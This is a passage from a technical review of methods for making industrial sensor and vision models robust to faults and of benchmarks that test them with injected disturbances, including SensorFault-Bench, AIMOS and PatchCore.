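Each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so with K = 7 a disturbed example takes about eight times as much computing as a clean one. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) use 7 or 20 steps and disturb a quarter or half of each batch, which requires roughly 3 to 11 times the computing of ordinary training.

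Adversarial training should help with small changes in any direction, including deliberate attacks, but it does not necessarily encourage a model to use spare sensors. In the furnace example, the worst change adds ε(|w₁| + |w₂|) to the size of the error, which is ε whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 1 and 0. The second thermometer offers no protection because the worst change moves both thermometers in the same direction. Random noise moves them independently, which is the better assumption if each thermometer has its own wiring. If they share a faulty power supply, a common error is the better assumption.

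### Robust losses and ensembles

A robust loss function uses the same data as ordinary training but gives large errors less influence. The Huber loss, for example, is quadratic for small errors e and linear for large ones:

L(e) = e²/2 if |e| ≤ c, and c|e| − c²/2 otherwise

If a plant measures the same product five times and records 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, the estimate that minimises the squared error is the mean, 20. The estimate that minimises the Huber loss with c = 1 is 10.25.

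The robust loss needs almost no extra computing, though someone has to choose c. It should help when the training labels contain spikes or typing errors. It offers little direct protection against a sensor that fails in use, because it changes how training treats errors, not how the finished model treats its inputs. If the 60 came from a rare but real operating condition, the robust loss trains the model to neglect the case that may matter most to the plant.

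An ensemble trains several models, usually with different random starting weights or different samples of the data, and averages their outputs. If each of M models has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces the error variance to 36% of s², the variance of a single model's error. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls only to 92%, so the benefit depends on how different the models' errors are. Training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as one.

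An ensemble should reduce the random part of a model's error, but it helps much less when all its members use the same faulty thermometer. Giving the members different sensors helps more. If three models each use their own thermometer and one thermometer is faulty, they might estimate 200, 201 and 230 degrees. The faulty reading pulls the mean up to about 210, but the median is 201. Many machines don't have enough sensors for each model to work on its own.

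### Training for the worst group

Robust losses reduce the influence of hard cases, whereas group-robust training increases it. The engineer sorts the training data into groups, such as day and night images, and chooses the weights that minimise the error in the worst group:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where n_g is the number of examples in group g. This is one kind of distributionally robust training, which minimises the error under the worst distribution in a chosen set instead of under the training distribution. Here the set contains every possible mix of the groups. The average error of a mix can't exceed the error in its worst group, so it is enough to look at the groups one at a time.

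The inspection model from the earlier example, model A, was wrong on 1% of daytime images and 20% of night images. A hypothetical model B is wrong on 3% by day and 8% by night.

| Model | Day errors | Night errors | Average, 90% day | Worst group | Average, 50% day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 20% | 10.5% |
| B | 3% | 8% | 3.5% | 8% | 5.5% |

If 90% of the training images come from the day shift, the average-error rule picks model A and the worst-group rule picks model B. Model A is the better choice as long as fewer than one image in seven comes from the night shift. Above that share, model B makes fewer errors, and its error rate is at most 8% for any mix of the two groups.

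The software gives each group a weight q_g and trains on the weighted average of the group losses. After each step, it multiplies every q_g by exp(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's current loss and η sets how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. For example, if day and night images start with equal weights and have losses of 0.01 and 0.20, one update with η = 5 raises the weight of the night images from 0.50 to 0.72.

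Giving more weight to groups with higher training loss adds little computing, but every training example needs a group label, and accuracy falls in the easier groups. The method also works poorly for small groups. A large network can memorise 100 night images, which brings their training loss close to zero, and reweighting them then has almost no effect. If a fifth of the night labels are wrong, however, the night loss may stay high whatever the network does, and training will neglect the daytime images for no benefit.

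Group-robust training should help when the proportions of known conditions change. It offers no guarantee for conditions that have no group in the training data, such as dusk or a lens covered in oil. A team could add simulated faults as extra groups, so that training focuses on the fault the model handles worst.

### Reversible instance normalisation

Forecasting models often fail when a process moves to a level that the training data did not contain. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) removes the level before the forecast and restores it afterwards. For a window of readings x with mean μ, a simplified version is

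ŷ = μ + g(x − μ)

where g is the forecasting network. The full method also divides by the window's standard deviation and later multiplies by it. It adds almost no computing and works with many kinds of network.

Suppose a network has learned a signal that cycles through 9, 10, 11, 10 around a level of 10, so the next value is 9. The level may then rise by 2, or the sensor may start to read 2 too high.

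| Situation | Readings | Mean | After subtraction | Forecast | True next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9, 10, 11, 10 | 10 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Process rises by 2 | 11, 12, 13, 12 | 12 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Sensor reads 2 too high | 11, 12, 13, 12 | 12 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 11 | 9 |

RevIN follows the real change perfectly, and would do the same for a rise of 200. But the faulty sensor produces the same readings, so the forecast is 2 too high. Adding a constant c to every reading raises μ by c and leaves x − μ unchanged, so the forecast always rises by exactly c, however g is trained. A network without RevIN could use other sensors to correct part of the offset.

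When the faulty sensor is only an input and not the quantity to forecast, however, RevIN removes a constant offset completely, because it normalises each sensor separately. It also removes the sensor's true level, which may matter if, for example, a motor behaves differently when it is hot.

Windmann and colleagues found that RevIN increased the average degradation under constant offsets and stuck sensors on all four datasets. They suggest that faults distort the window's mean and standard deviation, although their tests did not isolate this cause. RevIN seems a good choice when the level of the process actually changes and the sensors are reliable, but a poor one when offsets are common.

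### Pretraining on sensor failures

The methods so far train a model directly on its final task. In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) first train a network to repair faulty sensor data. Their task was to estimate a car's lateral (sideways) velocity, which is expensive to measure, from 11 ordinary signals such as steering angle and acceleration. The training data came from expert drivers in a 1963 Corvette on a race track.

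The method works in five steps:

1. Cut the recordings into one-second windows of 20 readings per signal.
2. Divide each batch into three parts, one for each type of fault, and select about 10% of the readings. The selected stretches are long enough to cover a whole signal on average.
3. Replace the selected readings with the signal's average, add a constant offset of up to three standard deviations in either direction, or add random noise.
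4. Train a transformer, a type of neural network, to reconstruct the original readings. It does not receive a list of the faulty ones.
5. Freeze the part of the network that encodes the signals, discard the part that reconstructs them, and train a small new network to estimate lateral velocity from the encoding.

The loss in step 4 counts only the disturbed readings:

L = Σ_j (1/|M_j|) Σ_{m in M_j} (x_m − x̂_m)²

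Here M_j is the set of readings disturbed by fault type j, x_m is an original reading and x̂_m is its reconstruction. To repair a faulty signal, the network must estimate its value from the other signals. Step 4 needs no labels, so it could also use recordings without measured lateral velocity. Step 4 took 600 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the final step, and the whole run took about three hours on one H100 graphics processor.

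Brandt and colleagues compared this network, pretrained on all three faults, with one trained directly on the task and one pretrained only on averages. It had the lowest error under offsets. It was better than the directly trained network on clean data from the same track and equal to it on a track outside the training data. Pretraining on averages alone gave the best results when a sensor's readings were replaced by its average, but did worse than no pretraining under offsets on the new track. Both pretrained networks were trained for equally long, so this last comparison is good evidence that the choice of faults matters.

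The pretrained network also performed well on doubled signals, a fault that was not in its training. This is only weak evidence that it is protected against unknown faults, because doubling a signal that hardly changes within a second is almost the same as adding a constant offset. Brandt and colleagues treat offsets as a stand-in for drift, scaling and some other faults in short windows, and suggest adding more fault types for longer windows.

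In a later trial of a version of the method, a modified Lexus LC 500 drove itself on a test track while software disturbed one wheel-speed sensor at a time. The network estimated the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, and the controller used the estimate to steer. With the directly trained network, the safety driver had to intervene within seconds on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual track limits on the second. With the pretrained network, the car stayed on course. However, faults in the forward-speed sensor made the car unstable even with the pretrained network.

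The result on the track is impressive, but it rests on very few runs. The main comparison was with a network trained directly, without simulated faults, so it remains unclear how much of the benefit comes from pretraining and how much from including faults.

Results were more mixed in the 2026 benchmark by Brandt and colleagues. On recordings from the same racing database, pretraining reduced the average error under faults from 0.21 to 0.18 metres per second, but raised the clean error from 0.112 to 0.148. The earlier gain on clean data did not reappear, perhaps because the benchmark tuned the ordinary transformer separately for each dataset. For estimating heart rate from a wrist sensor, pretraining raised the clean error from 6.9 to 15.5 beats per minute and the error under faults from 12.5 to 23.5.

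### Physics-informed training

Engineers often know something about a process that the training data doesn't show. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, review ways of using such knowledge to diagnose machines and predict failures. Engineers can add simulated data to the training set, build a law into the structure of the model, or penalise predictions that break the law. The penalty version minimises

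L_total = L_data + λ L_physics

where L_physics measures how far the predictions depart from the equation and λ sets how much that matters. A law in the structure is a hard constraint, while a penalty only makes violations less likely. Hybrid approaches instead couple a machine learning model with a separate physical model. The cost is mostly in expert time, because someone has to know the right equation.

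Training a model to obey physical laws should help when data are scarce or noisy, since it rules out impossible predictions, but it does not automatically help with a faulty sensor. For example, the heat that cooling water carries away is Q = ṁcΔT, where ṁ is the flow, c the heat capacity of water and ΔT the rise in temperature. With a flow of 1 kilogram per second and a rise of 10 degrees, Q is about 42 kilowatts. If the outlet thermometer reads 2 degrees high, a model that satisfies the equation exactly still estimates 50.4 kilowatts, which is 20% too much. Detecting the fault requires a second source of information, such as the power supplied to the machine.

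Braun and colleagues selected 212 studies and discuss 129 of them in detail. These studies consistently reported that models using physics predicted better than conventional models. But Braun and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence for claims about some other weaknesses of data-driven models, such as poor generalisation. They also list models robust enough for use on running equipment as a goal for future research, so their review offers little support for the idea that physics makes a model robust.

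The reported gains are also hard to combine into one estimate. Most studies solve one specific problem, often with lithium-ion batteries or bearings, and the review calls for benchmarks that compare different ways of including physics. Averaging a 20% lower error in predicting battery life with a 20% lower error in diagnosing a noisy bearing would mean little, because the two errors measure different things. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes, so the consistent improvement is less convincing than it looks.

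### Protection against one disturbance may not extend to another

Different disturbances need different remedies. Averaging 20 readings from one thermometer reduces independent noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, but leaves a constant offset unchanged. To correct the offset, a model has to compare the thermometer with other sensors, and training on noise may teach it only to average.

In a 2026 benchmark, Brandt and colleagues applied adversarial training, sensor dropout and fault pretraining to the same type of transformer on nine datasets, from air quality to battery charge, and disturbed one sensor at a time. The table shows each method's change in error compared with ordinary training, recalculated from the study's averages. Negative numbers are improvements.

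| Condition | Adversarial training | Sensor dropout | Fault pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | +33% | +27% | +20% |
| Sensor stuck at one value | −21% | −13% | −31% |
| Constant offset | −17% | −2% | −28% |
| Linear drift | −9% | +6% | −21% |
| Noise | −3% | +30% | +1% |
| Wrong gain | −4% | +13% | +1% |
| Outliers | +17% | +29% | +1% |
| Clipped readings | +21% | +9% | +9% |
| Sensor replaced by its average | −2% | −24% | −15% |

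No method improved every row, and all three made the model worse on clean data. Sensor dropout worked best when software replaced the faulty sensor's reading with that sensor's average, which is almost exactly what the training had simulated. Degradation was then only 1.03, but this requires a reliable detector for faulty sensors. Under noise, the same training raised the error by 30%.

Even training on a fault does not guarantee robustness to it. Fault pretraining included noise but left the error under noise almost unchanged. Degradation under noise fell from 1.84 to 1.53 only because the error on clean data rose.

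Adversarial training with changes of at most 0.3 standard deviations also reduced the error under offsets of up to 3 standard deviations. Each result comes from a single training run per dataset, so differences of a few percent mean little, but larger ones are less likely to be due to chance. Windmann and colleagues likewise found no method that helped consistently across their datasets and models.

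The choice of model can matter more than the training method. Without any special training, CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had a 2% lower error than the ordinary transformer on clean data and a 21% lower error under faults. Fault pretraining, the best of the three methods by this measure, lowered the transformer's error under faults by only 11%. The trees probably do better because they compare each reading with fixed thresholds, so once a reading is above the highest threshold, increasing it further does not change the prediction. For sensor data, it therefore seems sensible to try a tree model before adversarial training.

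*Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) reports a similar partial transfer with cameras. The researchers trained π0.5, a model that controls robots, with a black image in place of a camera's view in 20% of the training samples. They then tested it with a camera frozen on an old image, a fault absent from this training. The training raised the success rate from 2.7% to 53.0% with the whole-scene camera frozen, and from 0% to 30.0% with the wrist camera frozen.

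With both camera faults, the model has to rely on other inputs, so some transfer between them is unsurprising. But a frozen image is harder to recognize as faulty than a black one because it looks normal, and the model has to detect that it no longer matches the robot's movements. This difference probably also explains why sensor dropout helps with missing readings but does little about offsets.

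It is better to train on most of the common faults in the maintenance records, and keep a few types for testing, than to train on every fault at once. Training on every fault may work for a short list, but it can reduce accuracy on clean data more, and no list contains every fault that will occur in a plant. Windmann and colleagues use seven fault types for training and eight others for testing. The test types should differ in kind from the training types, since a model trained on offsets will probably pass a test on slow drift.

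## Testing models with injected disturbances

To test a model with injected disturbances, engineers run it twice on the same examples, once as recorded and once after software adds noise, blur or a sensor fault. The correct outputs stay the same, so any extra error comes from the disturbance. Engineers can repeat the test at any severity without waiting for a sensor to fail.

### Finding the severity a model tolerates

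The French research programme Confiance.ai has a general procedure for such tests, which Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe:

1. State the requirement as the largest tolerable deviation from the model's clean behaviour at a given severity of a given disturbance.
2. Choose a tool that suits the data, the model and the disturbance.
3. Apply the disturbance to the test data, run the model and measure its performance.
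4. Compare the result with the model's performance on the clean test data.
5. If the deviation is within the tolerance, the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly too large, lower the severity and repeat until it is within the tolerance. If it is far too large, stop and report the failure.

Suppose a weld inspection model classifies 98% of clean images correctly, and the requirement allows accuracy to fall by at most 2 percentage points, to 96%, at a blur of 4 pixels. The model scores 95.5% at 4 pixels, 95.8% at 3 and 96.4% at 2. It fails the requirement, but the team now knows that it tolerates a blur of 2 pixels. They can stiffen the camera mount to keep blur within that limit, or retrain the model.

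The procedure leaves "slightly" and "far" to the engineer's judgement. It also ends as soon as a model passes, so it doesn't show how much margin the model has. Awadid and Robert mention testing down to a severity of almost zero as an alternative. Running a model on a few more altered copies takes little compute, so it seems better to test a fixed series of severities, including some above the requirement, and plot the whole curve. A model that loses 1 point at 4 pixels and 30 points at 5 would pass, but it is a poor choice for a line that vibrates.

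The programme's partners tried the procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection. Awadid and Robert call this experience highly valuable, but the results are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how well the models did.

Tests on sensor data need disturbances specific to such data. *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings* (Benedick, Robert and Le Traon, 2021) describes tests that swap readings a few positions apart or replace deleted readings with reconstructed values. Both faults are realistic because some network protocols neither keep messages in order nor resend lost ones. Robustness varied widely across seven algorithms and 20 public sensor datasets. Benedick and colleagues tried to predict robustness with decision trees, which would have made some of the testing unnecessary, but found this difficult. A team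 therefore probably has to test its own model on its own data.

### Metamorphic testing and AIMOS

Comparing two accuracy figures can hide changes in individual outputs. If blur turns 3% of a weld model's outputs from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 1 point, although 5% of the outputs have changed. Metamorphic testing counts these changes. An engineer specifies how the output should respond to a known change in the input, and software checks whether it does. For a disturbance, the output should stay the same. This check doesn't require the correct output, so engineers can run it on unlabelled photographs from the production line.

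The French research institute CEA-List developed a tool for this, called AIMOS, as part of Confiance.ai. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes two uses. For Renault, engineers used AIMOS to rank models that inspect rear-axle welds by how stable they were as image quality worsened. For Airbus, they tested 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, by checking whether each network chose the mirror-image manoeuvre when another drone approached from the mirror-image angle. The test did not require knowing the correct manoeuvre for any encounter. Forty-two networks were more than 95% stable, and the other three were only 60% to 70% stable.

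A model that classifies every weld as good would also pass, so a metamorphic test can supplement a test with labels but not replace it.

Awadid and Robert match the image disturbances in AIMOS to physical causes:

| Disturbance | Physical cause |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Electrical noise |
| Poisson noise | Heat |
| Gaussian blur, horizontal or vertical motion blur | Vibration of the camera |
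| Lost pixels, columns or lines | Failure of the camera's sensor |
| Defocus blur | Changes in focus |

Knowing the cause of a disturbance helps to set its severity in a test. In the Renault weld images, a millimetre spans about 20 pixels, so a movement of 0.1 millimetres during the exposure smears the image over about 2 pixels. The ODD for those welds has no limit on blur, and measuring the vibration on the line could supply one.

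Teams that depend on a public testing tool should also check that somebody still maintains it. Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source robustness tools and classified only five as active on 21 January 2026.

### Eight sensor faults on four datasets

SensorFault-Bench, the benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, uses injected disturbances to test forecasting models. Its data and code are public. Each model receives 96 hours of readings and forecasts the values that follow. The software disturbs only these readings, not the future values used for scoring.

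| Dataset | Input signals | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | 12 | Fine-particle pollution, 6 hours ahead |
| Wind turbine | 65 | Power output, 6 hours ahead |
| Power transformer | 7 | All 7 signals, 96 hours ahead |
| Traffic | 862 | Road occupancy at all 862 sensors, 96 hours ahead |

The eight faults change the recorded values, their timing or their availability. Magnitudes are in standard deviations of the training data.

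| Fault | Type | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Value | Adds a constant 0.75 |
| Attenuation | Value | Shrinks the signal to a quarter |
| Noise | Value | Adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | Value | Adds 7.5 to one reading per affected signal |
| Time stretch | Timing | Slows half of the input window fivefold |
| Time compression | Timing | Speeds up half of the window tenfold, repeating the last value if the data run out |
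| Stuck sensor | Availability | Repeats one reading for almost the whole window |
| Missing data | Availability | Repeats the last reading of every signal for about half of the window |

For each test window, the software draws a severity uniformly between 0 and 1. Severity also determines how many signals the fault affects, from one up to half of them, but missing data always affects all of them. The Beijing data have 11 continuous signals, so drift adds 0.375 to three of them at a severity of 0.5 and 0.75 to six at full severity.

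Windmann and colleagues trained up to 40 versions of each model and chose the one with the lowest error on clean validation data. They then applied the faults to 10,000 test windows per dataset. A plant must likewise choose a model before it knows which sensor will fail. The seven faults reserved for training are different from the eight test faults, but some are similar. For example, linear drift resembles the benchmark's "drift", which is actually a constant offset.

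### Why one score is not enough

For each fault p, the benchmark calculates degradation as

D_p = MSE_p / MSE_clean

where MSE_clean is the mean squared error on clean test data and MSE_p is the error under the fault, averaged over all severities. Because these are squared errors, a degradation of 1.44 means that typical errors are about 20% larger. The worst-scenario degradation is the largest of the eight values:

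D_w = max_p D_p

Taking the maximum prevents good results on seven faults from hiding a failure on the eighth.

Suppose a fault raises model A's error from 0.30 to 0.45 and model B's from 0.40 to 0.48. Degradation, the error under the fault divided by the clean error, is 1.5 for A and 1.2 for B. B is therefore less sensitive to the fault, but its error during the fault is still higher than A's. Windmann and colleagues therefore report clean error, worst-scenario degradation and error under the worst fault. Any two of these determine the third, but each can rank the models differently.

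On the traffic data, for example, the error of PatchTST, a neural network, rises from 0.453 when the data are clean to 0.759 under its worst fault, a degradation of 1.68. A simple rule that repeats the previous day has a degradation of only 1.21, with its error rising from 1.270 to 1.537, because it was already so inaccurate on clean data.

The worst fault can differ between models, so comparing their errors under the worst fault may mean comparing them on different faults. If a plant mainly has trouble with sticking sensors, it should compare the models on that fault alone.

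Averaging over severities also makes the scores understate the effect of severe faults. Windmann and colleagues repeated the test with mild faults more common, which lowered the average severity from a half to a third. For DLinear, a linear model, the extra error caused by noise on the Beijing data fell to 45% of its earlier value. This would be consistent with extra error that grows roughly as severity to the power of 2.4. If so, DLinear's reported degradation of 1.63 corresponds to about 3.2 at full severity.

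### Which models coped with the faults

Windmann and colleagues compared seven forecasters. They trained five on each dataset: DLinear, GRU (a recurrent network), ModernTCN (a convolutional network), PatchTST (a transformer) and TSMixer (built from simple fully connected layers). The sixth, SeasonalNaive, repeats either the last value or the last day. They used the seventh, Chronos-2, without further training; it is a foundation model already trained on other data.

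| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Lowest degradation | Lowest error under worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | GRU, 0.281 | TSMixer, 1.15 | GRU, 0.352 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 1.06 | GRU, 0.368 |
| Power transformer | PatchTST, 0.431 | GRU, 1.06 | DLinear, 0.548 |
| Traffic | PatchTST, 0.453 | DLinear, 1.18 | ModernTCN, 0.728 |

On three of the four datasets, the most accurate model on clean data was not the most accurate under faults. The same models came first in every comparison when Windmann and colleagues repeated the training with two more random seeds. But choosing the model with the lowest clean error raised the error under faults only modestly. Under its worst fault, that model's error was 3% to 8% above the best on those three datasets, and at most 12% above it in the repeat runs.

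The result also depends on how severe the faults are. When mild faults were more common, the model with the lowest error on clean data also had the lowest error under faults on both the traffic and wind turbine data, though its margin on the wind turbine data was only 0.001. The benchmark supports testing models under faults, but it is weaker evidence that choosing a model by its error on clean data usually leads to a bad choice.

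Chronos-2 did poorly. On the Beijing data, its clean error (0.349) was about the same as that of repeating the last value (0.353), and on the wind turbine data it was higher (0.401 against 0.389). On the traffic data, its clean error of 0.602 was lower than that of three of the trained models, but a stuck sensor raised its error to 1.150, the highest of any model except SeasonalNaive. Its degradation was the highest of any model on both the traffic data (1.91) and the power transformer data (1.45).

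Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 has to infer from context whether a flat signal means a failed sensor or a steady process. They did not test this explanation. They also tested only one foundation model, and a model trained further on the plant's data might do better.

The most surprising result was how much robustness depended on the random seed. On the Beijing data, PatchTST had a degradation of 1.38 and 1.35 in two training runs and 3.46 in the third, while its error on clean data stayed between 0.330 and 0.338. In the third run, a single spike in the input was enough to ruin its forecasts.

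Windmann and colleagues examined the 14 versions from that run whose clean validation error was within 3% of the best. Four of them had both a larger network and a high learning rate, and their degradation averaged 2.39, against 1.33 for the other ten. The version that came second on clean validation was 0.7% worse than the first there, but its error under its worst fault was 0.456, compared with 1.154 for the first. When several versions are nearly tied on clean data, it therefore seems worth testing all of them with injected faults before choosing one. For most other models, the three runs differed little, and degradation varied by at most 0.12 in 18 of the 20 combinations of trained model and dataset.

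### Which faults did the most damage

Value faults, especially noise, degraded model performance the most on the Beijing and wind turbine data, while stuck sensors and missing data degraded it the most on the power transformer and traffic data. Neither timing fault was the worst for any model in the main run.

The datasets differ in too many ways to explain this pattern directly, so Windmann and colleagues varied the task on the power transformer data. When the models forecast only the oil temperature instead of all seven signals, the worst fault changed from an availability fault to a value fault for all seven models at 96 hours ahead and for six at 6 hours ahead. Changing how far ahead the models forecast made much less difference. A plant that reuses a published list of dangerous faults could therefore test for the wrong ones if it forecasts a different quantity.

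Forecasting oil temperature 6 hours ahead also produced degradations of 5.6 to 7.5, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 for forecasting all seven signals 96 hours ahead. The degradations were high mostly because the task was easy, with a clean error of only about 0.02. Even under the worst fault, the error was no more than 0.16.

### Which training methods helped

The next table shows how much each method changed worst-scenario degradation compared with ordinary training of the same model. Each entry is the range across three training runs, after averaging over the five trained models (four for reversible instance normalisation, because PatchTST already includes something similar). Negative numbers are improvements.

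| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Power transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Training with random noise | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.06 to −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Training with simulated faults | −0.22 to +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Ensemble | −0.42 to +0.09 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.02 |
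| Robust loss | −0.03 to +0.36 | +0.02 to +0.14 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Reversible instance normalisation | +0.04 to +0.10 | +0.04 to +0.14 | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.27 to +0.29 |

Adversarial training and random noise helped where value faults did the most damage, which makes sense because both methods change the readings' values. Training with simulated faults helped consistently only on the traffic data. Its best result on the Beijing data, −0.22, comes almost entirely from the run in which PatchTST was so sensitive to spikes. Without PatchTST, the improvement in that run was 0.02.

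A method can raise degradation and still be useful. On the traffic data, adversarial training lowered the clean error in all three runs and the error under the worst fault in two of them. Degradation rose because the clean error fell by a larger proportion. Ensembles lowered the clean error on every dataset in every run, so they are a fairly safe choice for a plant that has enough computing power to run them.

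Reversible instance normalisation raised both degradation and the average error under the worst fault on every dataset in every run. It lowered the clean error on the power transformer and traffic data, so a team that tested only on clean data would probably have adopted it. In the test where milder faults were more common, however, it lowered the error under the worst fault by 0.029 on the power transformer data and left it almost unchanged on the traffic data.

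Windmann and colleagues also tried choosing each method's settings by its error on validation data containing the eight test faults. This changed 18 of the 28 choices and roughly doubled the benefit of random noise on the wind turbine data, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Knowing which faults will occur helps somewhat, but plant operators rarely know this when they select a model.

### Disturbances that arise during a task

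A robot's movements change what its cameras show next, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests this with simulated robot arms that follow written instructions, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. The benchmark has 22 shifts that are present when a task starts and 20 that arise while the robot is working. For example, the tin may start in an unfamiliar place, or move after the robot has begun to reach for it. Reviewers checked that a robot could still complete each of the 1,648 altered tasks, 335 of which are for evaluation.

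Without disturbances, the 17 models succeeded in 64% to 98.5% of attempts. Shifts present from the start lowered the success rate by 25 to 42 percentage points, and shifts during the task lowered it by 17 to 33. As in forecasting, disturbances changed the ranking. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 without disturbances (97.8% versus 93.3%), but less often when shifts arose during the task (70.1% versus 73.8%).

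Similar changes could have very different effects depending on when they occurred. The model LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the object's target location was changed before the task began, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the task. Changes to the camera had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when they were made before the task and 60.8% when they were made during it. This may be partly because the robot has less left to do with the unfamiliar view when the camera moves late. A team that tested only one timing would badly misjudge how the model performs under the other.

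The researchers tested whether models use what they see after a disturbance by freezing the camera images just before it. When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of attempts with live images and in none with frozen ones. The study subtracts the benefit of live images in undisturbed tasks from this 5.4-point gain, which gives −46.1 points. That figure is easy to misread, because a model that succeeds in only 5.4% of attempts with live images cannot gain more than 5.4 points from them.

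Pausing the robot after a disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of five models and lowered it by 16 for OpenVLA-OFT. With the pause, Cosmos Policy would succeed in 98.2% of attempts, slightly more than its 97.5% without disturbances. The pause probably gives brief disturbances time to end, so it may help much less with a permanent change, such as a camera knocked out of place.

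Five models each succeeded in 70% to 99% of attempts under four individual shifts, but in only 9% to 13% under three combinations of those shifts. If the shifts had caused failures independently, π0.5 would have succeeded in about 65% of attempts under one of the pairs, but it succeeded in 12.5%. Nearly all the success rates under combinations are close to one in eight, which is what would happen if every model nearly always completed the same one of the eight evaluation tasks and failed the other seven. Results for each task would show whether this happened. If it did, the combinations may have made those seven tasks almost impossible, and we could learn little about the models from the result.

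The researchers also trained π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks, covering five types of shift. On the evaluation tasks, its average success under those shifts rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success with a changed camera reached only 20.8%. The training and test tasks differed, but the types of shift were the same, so the results show that the training carries over to new tasks but not whether it carries over to new disturbances. SensorFault-Bench is stricter about overlap between training and test disturbances.

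### What recorded faults would add

Both benchmarks depend on simulated disturbances. SensorFault-Bench applies only one fault at a time, but in a plant one cause can produce several faults at once. Windmann and colleagues cite a recorded case in which a low battery affected every temperature sensor on a buoy, but their benchmark limits most faults to half of the signals. It also fills missing readings with the last value without marking them as missing in the model's input, so it does not measure how well a model would perform with that information.

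Windmann and colleagues used published fault sizes to guide some of the limits of the severity scale, but chose the final values so that they could compare datasets. The scale therefore does not estimate how severe faults are in the field. A drift of 0.75 standard deviations may be trivial for one sensor and impossible for another. The test with milder faults showed that the choice of severity values can change which model performs best.

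The forecasting benchmark also replays a fixed recording, so the forecast cannot affect the process. Suppose a furnace thermometer sticks at a low reading and a controller uses the forecast to set the heating. The controller adds heat and the furnace gets hotter, but the thermometer still shows the old value. The benchmark would miss this growing error because its recorded temperatures stay the same whatever the model predicts. LIBERO-Pro2.0 includes this kind of feedback, but only in simulation.

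Records of real faults would show how often each fault occurs, how large it is and which faults occur together. The choice of model can depend on frequency alone. On the traffic data, PatchTST is better than ModernTCN when the readings are clean and worse when data are missing. Based on the benchmark's figures, PatchTST would have the lower average error until gaps affected about 80% of the input windows. A plant might still choose ModernTCN if errors during an outage are much more expensive than errors at other times.

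To use such records, a team can look up in the maintenance log when someone repaired or replaced a sensor, run each candidate model on the readings from before the repair, and compare the forecasts with what happened next. This works if the faulty sensor was only an input. If it measured the quantity being forecast, the team needs a second instrument to provide the true values.

Windmann and colleagues recommend checking whether models rank in the same order under simulated and recorded faults. A dozen recorded faults would be too few to rank models with similar scores, but could show that the simulated version of a fault is much too mild or too severe. The team could then correct the simulation and use it to test conditions that have not yet occurred.

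## Testing visual inspection under real changes of light, view and background

Software can darken every pixel of an image by the same factor, but a new lamp also moves the highlights on a metal part and the shadows beside it. Several research groups have therefore photographed real products under changed conditions. They mostly test anomaly detectors, which are especially sensitive to new conditions because they flag anything that differs from their training images, even if it is not a defect.

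### How a memory-based detector works

PatchCore, a widely used detector from 2022, compares each part of a new image with stored examples of normal parts:

1. A network already trained on ordinary photographs turns each small patch of a normal image into a list of numbers, called a feature.
2. The software stores these features in a memory and drops near-duplicates.
3. For a new image, it computes the features in the same way and finds the distance from each one to the nearest stored feature.
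4. The largest distance becomes the image's score. If the score is above a threshold, the detector reports a defect.

With M as the memory and f(p) as the feature of patch p, and leaving out a small correction that PatchCore applies to the image score,

d(p) = min_{m in M} ‖f(p) − m‖ and s(x) = max_p d(p)

In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) take features from the network's middle layers and store a tenth of them in the detector's memory. Even a small dataset can produce a large memory. The one in *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026), built from 521 images of aircraft engine blades, holds 133,376 features, or 256 per image. The network's weights never change, so a plant can set up the detector for a new product by photographing normal examples.

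Suppose the only feature is the brightness of the patch. The memory contains values from 98 to 102, and the detector flags any patch more than 5 away from the nearest stored value. It finds a dark scratch with a brightness of 90, which is 8 away. A stronger lamp then adds 10 to every measurement. Clean metal now measures 108 to 112, which is 6 to 10 away from the nearest stored value, so the detector flags all of it. The scratch now measures 100, which is within the stored range, so the detector misses it.

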